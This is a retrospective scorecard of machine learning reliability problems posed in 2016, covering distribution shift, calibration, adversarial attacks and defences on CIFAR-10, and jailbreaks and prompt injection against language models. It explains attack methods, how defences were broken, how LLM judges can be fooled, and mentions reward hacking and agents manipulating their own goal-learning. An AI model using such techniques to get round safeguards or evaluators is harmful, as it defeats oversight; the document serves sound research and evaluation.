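# Machine learning reliability problems posed around 2016: a retrospective scorecard

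## What the workshops asked

Researchers who study the reliability of machine learning want to know when a system that has worked well so far will keep working well. This is hard to predict because the system learns from examples instead of following rules written by an engineer, and a good score on familiar examples is weak evidence about unfamiliar ones. In 2016 and 2017, a small group of researchers, mostly at universities, listed the open problems as they saw them in the invitations to three workshops called "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" and in one widely read paper, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". This report compares those lists with what has happened since.

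The comparison is useful because lists like these influence research funding. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) came out of a meeting that Singapore organised in May 2026 to draw public and private investment into safety research.

### Three workshops and a paper

The first workshop met in New York on 23 June 2016, at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). *CfP* (Steinhardt, 2016), the April call for papers, lists six organisers: Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang of Stanford, Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University, Adrian Weller of Cambridge, and Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of very advanced AI. Parts of the subject already had a following, and the conference programme, ICML's *All workshops at a glance*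 (2016), shows a separate workshop on anomaly detection the next day.

The second workshop met in Barcelona on 9 December 2016, at the Neural Information Processing Systems conference (then NIPS, now NeurIPS). Steinhardt (2016), in the September *CfP*, listed the organisers as Dylan Hadfield-Menell of Berkeley, David Duvenaud of Toronto, Weller, Liang and himself. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, one of the sponsors, counted 29 papers and described the purpose of the series as embedding safety in the wider field. According to the programme in the workshop book, NIPS (2016), engineers talked about rules and test scores for production systems, Ian Goodfellow about adversarial examples, Anca Dragan about learning reliable objectives, and Mykel Kochenderfer about the AI in an aircraft collision avoidance system. Some of the posters dealt with much more distant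 problems. Krakovna (2016), in *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, picked out one on whether robots should have off switches and another on a learning agent's incentive to manipulate the process that teaches it its goal.

Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt, Weller and Smitha Milli ran the third workshop, again at ICML, in Sydney on 11 August 2017 (programme in ICML, 2017).

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) appeared just before the New York meeting. Its six authors, including Steinhardt, worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Olah announced the paper on Google's research blog on 22 June in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016), where he complained that most earlier discussion of AI risk had been hypothetical and speculative. The paper is about accidents, defined as unintended harmful behaviour that results from poor design.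 It sets out five problems and illustrates each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

Two of the problems arise when a designer specifies the wrong goal. A robot rewarded only for moving a box may knock over a vase on the way, because its goal does not include keeping the vase intact. This is called a negative side effect. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess may cover the mess up or disable its own vision. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure used in training without doing what the designers meant. In "scalable oversight", the designer knows the right goal but cannot practically check it often. The robot should throw out sweet wrappers and keep mobile phones, but it cannot ask everyone in the office about every object. "Safe exploration" means trying out mopping strategies without putting a wet mop into an electrical socket. "Robustness to distributional shift"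 means that a robot trained in an office can cope with working on a factory floor.

Christiano, another of the authors, acknowledged in OpenAI's announcement that many of the problems were not new. The four lists are also not independent. In a blog post also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Karnofsky (2016) described four of the paper's authors as friends and technical advisers of the Open Philanthropy Project, which also sponsored the Barcelona workshop. A problem's appearance on all four lists therefore shows what one circle of people thought important, and should not count as four separate endorsements.

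### The basic terms, with one speech recogniser

Dario Amodei, the paper's first author, had worked on speech recognition. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute (Conn 2016, *Transcript*), he described a recogniser trained on recordings of unaccented American speakers with no background noise. It does very well on more speech of that kind but terribly on accented or noisy speech.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. It can occur in a place as ordinary as a café.

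A recogniser usually attaches a confidence to each word it outputs, and *calibration* is how closely that confidence matches how often the word is right. If a recogniser gives 1,000 words 90% confidence each and about 900 are right, it is well calibrated on those words. If it gives 1,000 words in the café the same confidence and only 600 are right, the gap is 30 percentage points. Researchers often summarise such gaps as the expected calibration error. They group predictions of similar confidence, measure the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A recogniser that gets only 60% of café words right is inaccurate, but it is well calibrated if it reports 60% confidence in them, and a user can then work around its errors.

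A system trained only on spoken English may encounter singing or Mandarin. These are *out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs*, meaning inputs of a kind absent from the training data, and *OOD detection* means flagging them so that the system can abstain or ask for help. The obvious method is to look for low confidence, but a classifier can be highly confident on meaningless inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. Part of the cause is how confidence is calculated. A standard classifier computes a raw score for each possible answer, raises the number *e* to the power of each score, and divides by the total to get probabilities. With two possible answers and raw scores of 5 and 2, the odds are *e*³ to 1, or about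 20 to 1, so the confidence is 95%. A modest lead in the raw scores therefore produces near certainty, whether or not the input makes sense. More encouragingly, Hendrycks and Gimpel also found that confidence tended to be *lower* on strange inputs than on correctly classified familiar ones, even where both figures were too high.

In the interview that Conn published, Amodei also gave an example from a real product, a Google photo application that had labelled people of colour as gorillas. He attributed this partly to training data dominated by white faces. He thought the system should have detected that the pictures were unlike any it was trained on and been cautious about labelling them.

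An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model get it wrong. For the speech recogniser, it could be a recording with a faint hiss added to make the model transcribe a different sentence. In a January 2016 talk, *Alternative Specifications in Machine Learning*, Liang, Steinhardt and Khani considered a system that errs on 1% of inputs. That rate may be tolerable if those inputs turn up at random, but an adversary will look for them. An agent that searches hard for high scores can also end up finding them, even without an adversary.

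Amodei and colleagues formulated most of this as one problem. A model is trained on a distribution of data called *p*₀ and then used on a possibly different one, *p*\*. Its makers have plenty of labelled examples (recordings with correct transcripts) from *p*₀ and few or none from *p*\*. They want the model to perform well on *p*\* often, and to detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. The second goal is worth pursuing even where the first cannot be met, because a speech recogniser that cannot follow a thick accent is still useful if it hands the call to a human.

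The second goal requires estimating a model's error rate on *p*\* from recordings alone, with no transcripts to check against. This is possible only with an assumption. A common one is *covariate shift*, which means that the mix of inputs changes but the relation between an input and its right answer stays the same, or *p*₀(*y*|*x*) = *p*\*(*y*|*x*), where *x* is the sound and *y* the word. An engineer can then reweight each training example by *p*\*(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*). If noisy clips make up 1% of the training data and half of the data in use, each noisy clip counts fifty times. If they make up only one in ten thousand clips of the training data, each counts five thousand times, and the estimate depends heavily on a few recordings. Amodei and colleagues also raised the more basic objection that nobody can test the assumption without labels from *p*\*, so it can be wrong without anyone noticing.

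Another approach, from Liang and colleagues, assumes that three parts of an input each give evidence about the answer, and that this evidence is independent once the true answer is fixed. If the three parts agree, the error is probably low, and if they disagree, it is high. Liang and colleagues ended by asking whether weaker assumptions would be enough.

### The five headings of December 2016

The September call is the fullest of the 2016 lists. Its organisers had in mind high-stakes uses such as self-driving cars and surgical assistants. Steinhardt sorted its questions under five headings.

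*Robustness* covered inputs that are new or that an adversary has chosen, models whose built-in assumptions are wrong ("mis-specification" in the call), and corrupted training data. It also covered training data that depends on the system's own behaviour, as when users notice how a system responds and change what they do to get the result they want.

The questions about *awareness* concerned a system's knowledge of its own limits. The organisers asked how a system could recognise and signal that its predictions were no longer reliable, and whether it could detect strange inputs and respond conservatively. They also wanted ways to detect when the environment had changed enough to require retraining, and when a model was mis-specified or badly calibrated.

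*Adaptation* was about what to do after a large change: little overlap between training data and the data in use, poor starting assumptions, or a shift in the relation between inputs and answers. The last of these breaks the covariate shift assumption. The organisers also asked how an autonomous agent should act in a radically new situation.

Unlike the other topics, *value learning* concerns what a system aims at. A value function is a rule that scores outcomes as better or worse. The organisers asked how a machine could learn a value function that balances every relevant consideration, how the machine should act while uncertain about that function, and how to ensure that the function reflects its users' values.

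*Monitoring* got two short questions: how to judge whether a large system is performing well, and what tools can help when something goes wrong.

### How the lists changed

The April 2016 call had three headings: robustness, adaptation and monitoring. Most of what became "awareness" was a single question under robustness, about identifying bad inputs and responding with caution. The call did not include calibration or corrupted training data, although Steinhardt had already asked about data that depends on the system's behaviour. It mentioned value learning only in a passing reference to agents that are uncertain about their loss function, the formula that scores their mistakes.

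Some of the rewording between April and September affects the scoring. In April the example of a large change was zero overlap between training and test data, and in September it was low overlap, which is much easier to handle. The April question on monitoring was how humans could meaningfully monitor a system, judge it for themselves and intervene, but the September version did not mention humans. The April call was for approaches that were principled or could provide performance guarantees. The September call was for approaches with "the potential to provide assurances of reliability", which is a weaker requirement. The opening paragraphs of the third call, Weller (2017), in *CfP*, mention neither guarantees nor assurances.

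That third call announced three aspects, then listed questions under seven headings. Robustness, awareness, adaptation and monitoring carried over word for word. Value learning was renamed "value alignment" but kept the same questions. Reward hacking and "human factors" were new, and the latter covered people who behave suboptimally or even adversarially towards the systems they use.

The official abstracts also differ. NeurIPS's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* lists four aspects for December 2016 and omits value learning, while ICML's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* lists three for 2017 and treats monitoring as part of the human context. The organisers evidently saw value learning as a borderline part of reliability. The scoring follows the wording of the full calls, which is a better guide to what the organisers hoped people would work on.

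### What to score, and how

Eight items cover most of the questions. The few they leave out include how an agent should behave in a radically new situation, and the paper's problems of side effects and safe exploration. Reward hacking falls under learning what people value, because it shows how the goal a designer wrote down can differ from the one they intended.

None of the calls for papers named a measure of success or a date. That is normal for such calls, but anyone scoring them in 2026 has to choose the measure, and the choice can decide the result. For example, a speech recogniser's error rate might fall over ten years from 10% to 2% on clean speech and from 40% to 10% on noisy speech. Errors on noisy speech would have dropped by three quarters, and the gap between the two conditions would have shrunk from 30 percentage points to 8. But the error rate on noisy speech would have gone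 from four times the rate on clean speech to five times, which sounds like failure. It would be fair to report any of these three results.

The remedy is to judge each item by several measures and to name them before presenting the evidence. Three terms in the table need defining. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried, within stated limits on what the attacker may do. An adaptive attack is one that somebody designs against a particular defence, knowing how it works. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within the stated limits can change the model's answer.

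| Item | Where it comes from | Yardsticks |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial inputs | Robustness, all three calls | Robust accuracy under adaptive attacks; how much certified defences guarantee; effort needed to break systems in use |
| Corrupted training data | Robustness, from September 2016 | Amount of bad data an attacker needs; whether defences survive adaptive attacks |
| Accuracy under shift | Robustness and adaptation; first goal of the 2016 paper | Accuracy on the new data; drop from familiar data to new |
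| Calibration under shift | Awareness, from September 2016 | Expected calibration error on shifted data; the paper's speech test |
| Detecting strange inputs | Robustness in April 2016, awareness afterwards | How well a detector separates strange from familiar inputs; whether the flags help in use |
| Estimating error without labels | The 2016 paper; implied by awareness and monitoring | Gap between estimated and true accuracy; strength of the assumptions needed |
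| Learning what people value | Value learning, value alignment, reward hacking | People's preferences between outputs; how often systems hack their rewards |
| Human monitoring | Monitoring, all three calls | Share of failures that overseers catch; how soon they catch them |

Two of these yardsticks deserve extra weight because they date from 2016 itself, so nobody could have picked them to suit the results. The first is a speech test. Amodei and colleagues proposed that someone train a state-of-the-art recogniser on a standard dataset and get well-calibrated output on a range of other test sets, such as noisy and accented speech, without harming performance on the original data. The recogniser could get words wrong on those other sets as long as its confidence matched its accuracy. This is the closest any of the four lists comes to a success test, though it has no numerical threshold. The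 second yardstick is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which Hendrycks and Gimpel adopted for detection in October 2016, two months before the Barcelona workshop. AUROC equals the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen strange input as stranger than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%.

Each item gets one of three verdicts, as of late 2026. It has *progressed* if a measure improved and the gain held up in tests by people who did not invent the method, preferably on data the inventors never saw. It has *stalled* if much work has barely improved the measure. It has been *reframed* if the field now studies a different question under the old name. For example, this would apply if developers trained speech recognisers on nearly every accent, stopped asking how well a model handles an accent missing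 from its training data, and kept the word "robustness" for some other test.

When the measures for an item disagree, the verdict should include that disagreement. A question that hardly anyone worked on counts as neglected, not stalled. These rules don't remove hindsight, because anyone choosing measures in 2026 already has some idea which ones make the field look good. A reader who prefers a different measure should be able to substitute it and see whether the verdict changes.

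## Attack and defence experiments on image classifiers

Much of the evidence on adversarial inputs, the first item in the table, comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, such as frogs, horses and trucks. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, and 10,000 of them are reserved for testing. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, includes an ordinary classifier for comparison. This classifier labels about 95% of the test photographs correctly, but its accuracy falls to 0% when an attacker can change every colour value by up to about 3% of its range.

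The 3% limit is a convention. A computer stores each pixel as three numbers (for red, green and blue) between 0 and 255, and the usual threat model lets the attacker change each number by up to 8. Researchers rescale the numbers to between 0 and 1, so they write the limit as 8/255. Most people still see the same frog in an attacked picture, but the exceptions matter. All the robust accuracies for CIFAR-10 below use this limit.

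### Why small changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the best-known explanation. It starts with a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, with a positive score meaning "cat" and a negative one "dog". To turn a cat into a dog, an attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight and raises every input that has a negative one, each by the maximum change allowed. Every change lowers the score, so the total drop equals the maximum change times the average size of a weight times the number of inputs.

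A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 inputs. If the average weight has size 0.01, an attacker who changes each input by 8/255 can move the score by 8/255 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.96. Each input contributes only about 0.0003, but together they are enough to make the classifier label a cat with a score of 0.9 as a dog. Random noise of the same strength does far less harm, because roughly half the changes push the score up and half push it down. If every weight has size 0.01, random changes of 8/255 typically move the score by about 0.017, which is 55 times less. So a classifier can cope well with grainy photographs and still fail completely against an attacker. Higher resolution doesn't help either, because it gives the attacker more inputs to change (unless the weights shrink to match).

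Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s, raising its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The attack could change each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range. That would be a lot for a photograph, but these digits are nearly pure black and white, and people could still read them easily.

A neural network is not linear, but it has a gradient, which lists how fast the loss (the score for the model's mistakes) would rise if each input rose slightly. The *fast gradient sign method* moves every input by the full allowance in whichever direction raises the loss. Against one digit-recognition network, it produced an error rate of 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. When Goodfellow and colleagues added such attacked digits to the training data, the error rate on new attacked digits fell to 17.9%. Adding random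 noise of the same strength to the training data left the error rate between 86% and 90%, as the arithmetic above would suggest.

The linear account is incomplete. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, a 2019 paper, tested its main assumption, that a network behaves like a single linear function near a given picture. The attacked picture lay many linear pieces away from the original. The linear account explains why having thousands of inputs is dangerous, but an attacker who computes the gradient once and takes one big step is relying on a gradient that soon becomes inaccurate.

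### Training on attacked pictures

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote attack and defence as a single problem:

min over *θ* of E[ max over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

Here *x* is a picture, *y* its right label, *θ* the model's adjustable numbers and *L* the loss. *S* is the set of allowed changes *δ*, which for CIFAR-10 can raise or lower each colour value by up to 8. Inside the brackets, the attacker picks the change that makes the loss as large as possible. E is the average of this worst-case loss over all pictures, and the trainer picks *θ* to minimise it. If the trainer could get it close to zero, hardly any allowed change would fool the model, whatever method the attacker used.

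Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with *projected gradient descent* (PGD). The attacker starts from a random point within the allowed range, computes the gradient, and moves each colour value a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss. The attacker then moves any value outside the allowed range back to its edge, which is the "projection", and repeats the process from the new point.

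A colour value of 100, for example, may end up anywhere between 92 and 108. From a random start at 103, steps of 2 might move it to 105, 107 and then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. The other 3,071 values have also moved by then, so the gradient for this one may have changed sign, in which case the next step lowers it to 106. A single large step would miss this change because it uses only the gradient at the starting point.

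*Adversarial training* uses this attack during training. For each batch of training pictures, the computer runs a new PGD attack against the model in its current state, keeps the correct labels, and adjusts the model to do better on the attacked pictures. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 for every picture. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated that with the ten-step version now in common use, each round of training takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

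The resulting model correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, 56.1% of pictures altered by the one-step fast gradient sign method and 45.8% of those altered by PGD with 20 steps. The same network with ordinary training reached 95.2% on unaltered pictures, so training for robustness lowered that accuracy by about eight points. Networks trained only against the one-step attack resisted it but had no resistance to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes learned nothing useful and gave the same answer for every picture.

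A robust accuracy of 45.8% would be misleading if a better attack could lower it to 5%, so Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several pictures. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack based on gradients alone would do much better, and invited others to try. The conjecture has held up well for this model. RobustBench, which uses stronger attacks, lists its robust accuracy as 44.04%, less than two points lower.

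### How other defences failed

Few rival defences did as well. Their inventors tested many of them with existing attacks and reported high robustness, but independent teams broke them within months.

*Defensive distillation*, which retrains a network on the output probabilities of an earlier one, was an early defence. Its inventors reported that it cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In July 2016, Carlini and Wagner explained in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* why the existing attacks had failed. Distillation inflates a network's raw scores, which pushes its top probability so close to 100% that small changes to the picture barely affect it. The gradient that the attacks rely on almost vanishes, even though adversarial examples still exist. Carlini and Wagner scaled the raw scores back down, made two other small changes, and succeeded on 96.4%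 of handwritten digits. In August they described three new attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which succeeded every time.

Some researchers then gave up on labelling attacked pictures correctly and tried to detect them instead, which is close to the "awareness" goal in the 2016 calls. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers and defeated them all. Six were much weaker than their inventors believed even against an attacker who did not know a detector was there. Against an attacker who did know, five of the ten gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple data such as handwritten digits.

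One of the ten, for example, added an extra category, "adversarial", to the classifier and trained it to put attacked pictures there. On handwritten digits, it flagged 98.5% of attacks by someone unaware of the defence. Carlini and Wagner then designed attacks that took the extra category into account and aimed for a particular wrong digit. They succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger than those needed without the defence. On CIFAR-10, for which the defence's inventors had made no claims, it had to wrongly flag 40% of ordinary pictures to catch even 70% of the attacks.

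Distillation failed because of *gradient masking*, in which a defence hides or scrambles the gradient without removing the adversarial examples. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner argued in 2018 that masking gives a false sense of security, and showed that an attacker can often recover a useful gradient, for example by using a different loss. According to *MUTEN* (2021), a paper on attacking models that mask their gradients, seven of nine defence papers at a leading machine learning conference in 2018 relied on gradient masking.

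Gradient masking can also arise by accident and make a model look far more robust than it is. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes an ordinary-looking network placed in front of a classifier, with no component designed to block gradients. On a sample of CIFAR-10 images, the combination was 90.8% accurate under a standard attack, but its true robust accuracy was under 20%.

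These failures led to stricter rules for testing. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argued that only adaptive attacks, which are designed for the specific defence being tested, provide much evidence, and that people who propose a defence should try as hard as they can to break it. A defence is robust only if no attack within the limits succeeds, and off-the-shelf attacks are evidence only about the older defences they were designed to break. New defences still failed after this advice. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and others published adaptive attacks on more recent defences and observed that breaking one no longer took new research ideas, only careful use of known methods.

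### A standard test, and what it misses

By then the field also had a standard test, *AutoAttack*, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020. It runs four attacks in a row and counts a picture as safe only if all of them fail. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. Another searches for the smallest change that alters the answer. The last, Square Attack, uses the model's output scores instead of gradients, so gradient masking does not stop it. AutoAttack has no settings to tune, so the inventor of a defence cannot accidentally choose weak ones. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 published defences, and *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of this literature, reports that the original papers had mostly overstated robust accuracy by more than ten percentage points.

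RobustBench ranks defences tested with AutoAttack. Four defences near the bottom, all from 2019 and 2020, have robust accuracies below 1.5%, and two of them appeared in papers at major conferences.

Passing AutoAttack still does not show that a defence is robust. A 2024 defence called "ensemble everything everywhere" blurs a picture to several resolutions, adds random noise, takes predictions from many layers of the network and combines them with a voting rule. It scored 62% under AutoAttack without any adversarial training, so it would have needed far less computation than its rivals. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, attacked it in stages, using 100 test pictures. PGD with 500 steps reduced accuracy to 54%. Next they built a copy with a simple average in place of the voting rule, attacked the copy, and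 tried the resulting pictures on the original, which reduced accuracy to 33%. Averaging the gradient over many random runs, to cancel out the noise, reduced it to 27.5%. With more steps, more averaging and a different loss, accuracy fell to 11%.

The attackers had made a mistake of their own. In an earlier version of their paper, a bug produced changes up to ten times larger than the rules allowed, and the defence's co-inventor, Stanislav Fort, found it. The corrected attack still broke the defence, but the episode is a reason to check attacks as carefully as defences. Zhang and colleagues concluded that among defences without a proof, only those based on adversarial training had lasted. (Certified defences are a separate matter.)

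RobustBench invites adaptive attacks from outsiders and ranks each model by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found. One defence from 2021 scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but images made to fool its underlying model lowered this to 64.20%. MeanSparse, an addition to already robust models, has the highest AutoAttack score on the list at 75.28%, but ranks second because an attack adapted to it lowered its accuracy to 73.10%.

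### CIFAR-10 scores from 2017 to 2026

The table gives the main steps on the leaderboard, using the best known robust accuracy for each model.

| Date | What was new | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Adversarial training with PGD (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Extra pictures without labels | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| October 2020 | Larger network, extra pictures | 91.10% | 65.87% |
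| March 2021 | Better ways of varying the training pictures | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic pictures from a better image generator | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2023 | The same number of synthetic pictures, redesigned network | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic pictures, better balance of network size and data (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

This is real progress by the standard set out earlier, because the gains held up under strong tests that the inventors did not design. Errors under attack fell from 56% to 26%, and accuracy on unaltered pictures also rose. The series is unusually clean for this field, and in 2021 forecasters were asked to predict how it would continue.

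Progress slowed, however, and came to require very large amounts of data and computation. The score rose by 22 points in about three years to October 2020, but by fewer than 8 in the next three and a half. Setting the 2024 record took 300 million synthetic images, or 6,000 for each of the 50,000 real training images in CIFAR-10, and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

Robust models also remain worse at classifying unaltered pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the models on RobustBench with classifiers that had no adversarial training. The best ordinary classifier gets 99.5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures right. The 2024 record holder gets 93.7%, so it makes more than twelve times as many mistakes. Part of that difference comes from the type of network. When Bunzel matched each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or similar design, the average gap was 7.6 points.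 On ImageNet, a collection of larger and more varied photographs, robust models averaged only 47% under attack, even though the attacker's allowance was half as large.

The leaderboard has hardly changed since. The 98 CIFAR-10 entries in Bunzel's July 2026 review all date from 2018 to 2024, and an April 2026 copy of RobustBench still lists the 2024 model first. This may be because further gains require too many resources or because researchers have moved on to other problems. The scores alone don't show which.

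In September 2026, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues reported a higher number, 76.63%, in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*. Their network consists of coupled oscillators, units that rotate and pull their neighbours into step. The network starts each run from a random state, so they tested it with a version of AutoAttack that averages the gradient over 20 random runs. The method needs no adversarial training, and the result would be a big advance if it held.

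The paper's own results give good reason to doubt the headline figure. Habibi and colleagues also tested the new model on adversarial pictures made for a different, ordinary network, and it got 70.59% right. An attacker with full knowledge of the new model could use the same pictures, so its true robust accuracy cannot be above 70.59%, which is below the 2024 record. Attacks made without knowledge of a model should be weaker than attacks made with full knowledge of it, and when they are stronger, gradient masking is a likely cause. Habibi and colleagues ran several checks for masking, some with good results, and they acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the score further. They also found that giving each oscillator four dimensions instead of two raised ordinary accuracy to 92% but cut robust accuracy to almost nothing, which they have no theory to predict. No outside team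 seems to have published an adaptive attack on the model yet. Until one does, the 2024 record of 73.71% is the score to use.

### The ceiling near 90%

It is natural to read 73.71% as 26 points short of success. Bartoldson and colleagues questioned this in the paper that set the record.

They began by asking whether more computing power would close the gap. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million adjustable numbers, on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic pictures from generators of varying quality. To the results they fitted *scaling laws*, formulas that predict the loss from the resources used. With perfect synthetic pictures, the main formula reduces to

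*L* = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β + *E*

where *N* is the size of the network and *D* the number of training pictures, and the other symbols are constants estimated from the data. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow. *E* does not, so it is the loss that would remain with unlimited resources.

The scaling laws were accurate near the data they were fitted to. They predicted results for image generators left out of the main fit, and they implied that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. Bartoldson and colleagues then trained a network less than a third of its size with the same computing budget, and it scored about one point higher.

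Extrapolated far beyond the data, the scaling laws predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Reaching human level would take about 10³⁰ operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues equate to roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time. That is hundreds of millions of times the computing used for the record. The details of such a long extrapolation deserve little trust, and it applies only to one family of networks with one training method. But the estimate would have to be too high by a huge factor for reaching human level through more computing alone to look practical.

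Human accuracy on this test is also about 90%, because the attack changes some pictures so much that their labels no longer fit. AutoAttack fooled the record model on 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, tried to label the attacked versions of those pictures. The people got about 64% right on average, and GPT-4 got 44%. The people did much better on the same pictures before the attack, so their errors were not simply due to bad photographs. Some of the attacked pictures no longer showed anything recognisable. Others had come to look like a different animal or object, including one labelled as a horse in which people no longer saw one.

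Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the pictures as invalid, meaning too few of the four testers could find the labelled object in them. In 39% of these, the model and most of the testers gave the same wrong answer. It is hard to call that a mistake by the model, because if the attack has turned a horse into a passable picture of something else, a classifier that still answers "horse" is wrong about what the picture shows.

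The 90% figure for people, 90.46% before rounding, assumes that people would correctly label all 7,371 attacked pictures that the model got right, which nobody checked. All three testers belonged to the team. Because the attack was aimed at the model, the figure measures how often the right answer remained visible to people, who might do much worse against an attack designed for them. This ceiling may also fall as models improve. Earlier work that Bartoldson and colleagues cite found that pictures made to fool robust networks fool people more often than pictures made to fool ordinary ones, so the test may produce more invalid pictures when used on better models.

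A score of 100% would now be a bad sign, since a model could reach it only by giving labels that no longer fit the pictures. Of the 26 points that the record model lacks, about 7 come from invalid pictures. The other 19 come from pictures in which at least some of the testers could still find the right object. If the invalid pictures are left out, the model's score rises to 79.5% and the estimate for people rises to 96.5%, so the gap stays at 17 points. The flaw in the test lowers the highest score a model should reach, but it does not explain why people still do so much better than the best model on a set of tiny pictures with ten possible answers.

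### Whether tiny pixel changes matter

A more basic objection is that this contest has little to do with security. Justin Gilmer and others argued in 2018 that few real attackers have reason to keep their changes tiny. Someone trying to get malware past a filter needs the program to keep working, but it doesn't have to look like the old version. A person uploading a banned picture can crop it or cover part of it. Even the standard example, a doctored road sign that confuses a self-driving car, is doubtful because hardly anyone would make money from it.

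Carlini and colleagues accept much of this. In their 2019 guidance they call the threat model "highly limited", but they defend working on it because it is precise enough to let researchers test and refute claims. They also argue that a system that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks, so resisting tiny changes is necessary though not sufficient.

The argument is sound when the real attacker can do everything the imaginary one can and more. Someone who uploads a picture file can alter every pixel slightly, crop the picture, or do both. The argument is weaker when the attacker has no access to the file. A person who puts a sticker on a road sign controls only a few patches of the scene, which somebody else's camera records from a changing distance, and cannot choose 3,072 separate values. A model might resist stickers and still fail on pixel changes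 that nobody could make in that setting.

These tests are also useful outside security because they can find rare failures, whether or not an attacker would ever exploit them. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing it. A deliberate search might find a failure quickly. In their 2016 talk, Liang and colleagues raised the same concern about agents that search hard for high scores.

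The evidence that pixel robustness is *insufficient* is much stronger. *Auto-ART* describes a benchmark that tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the most damaging combination of attack and strength for each model, the models did worse than random guessing.

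## Attack and defence experiments on language models

In the CIFAR-10 contest, each picture has one right label, the attacker may change each colour value by up to 8, and a computer can count the mistakes. None of these rules carries over to language models, which write free text. A question such as "which cleaning products are dangerous to mix?" has thousands of acceptable answers, and an attacker can type anything, at any length. Nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer, and a reply that protects one household could also help someone commit a poisoning.

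Most of the research concerns two kinds of attack. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to produce content its developer meant to block. A *prompt injection* is an instruction that an attacker hides in material the model reads while working for someone else, such as an email in a user's inbox. Both count as adversarial inputs, the first item on the scorecard. Robust accuracy has no agreed meaning for free text, so much of the evidence is about how much effort it takes to break systems in use.

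### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argued that the move to language models has made a slow field slower. They say the new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the old ones, which the field had not solved either. They posted their paper, *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (ML is machine learning, and LLMs are large language models), in February 2025 and published it at ICML 2026. Two of the four, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had spent years breaking defences for image classifiers.

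A researcher who wants to report how often a jailbreak works must first decide which answers count as harmful. In early studies, researchers just searched the reply for certain phrases. Most now use another language model as a judge, but many of these judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if it is useless. Attackers may also be able to fool the judge. If a developer filters a chatbot's output with a model much like the judge, the defence can get a near-perfect score without stopping the harmful answers that the judge overlooks. Human judges are also unreliable, since few people could tell whether bomb-making instructions would work.

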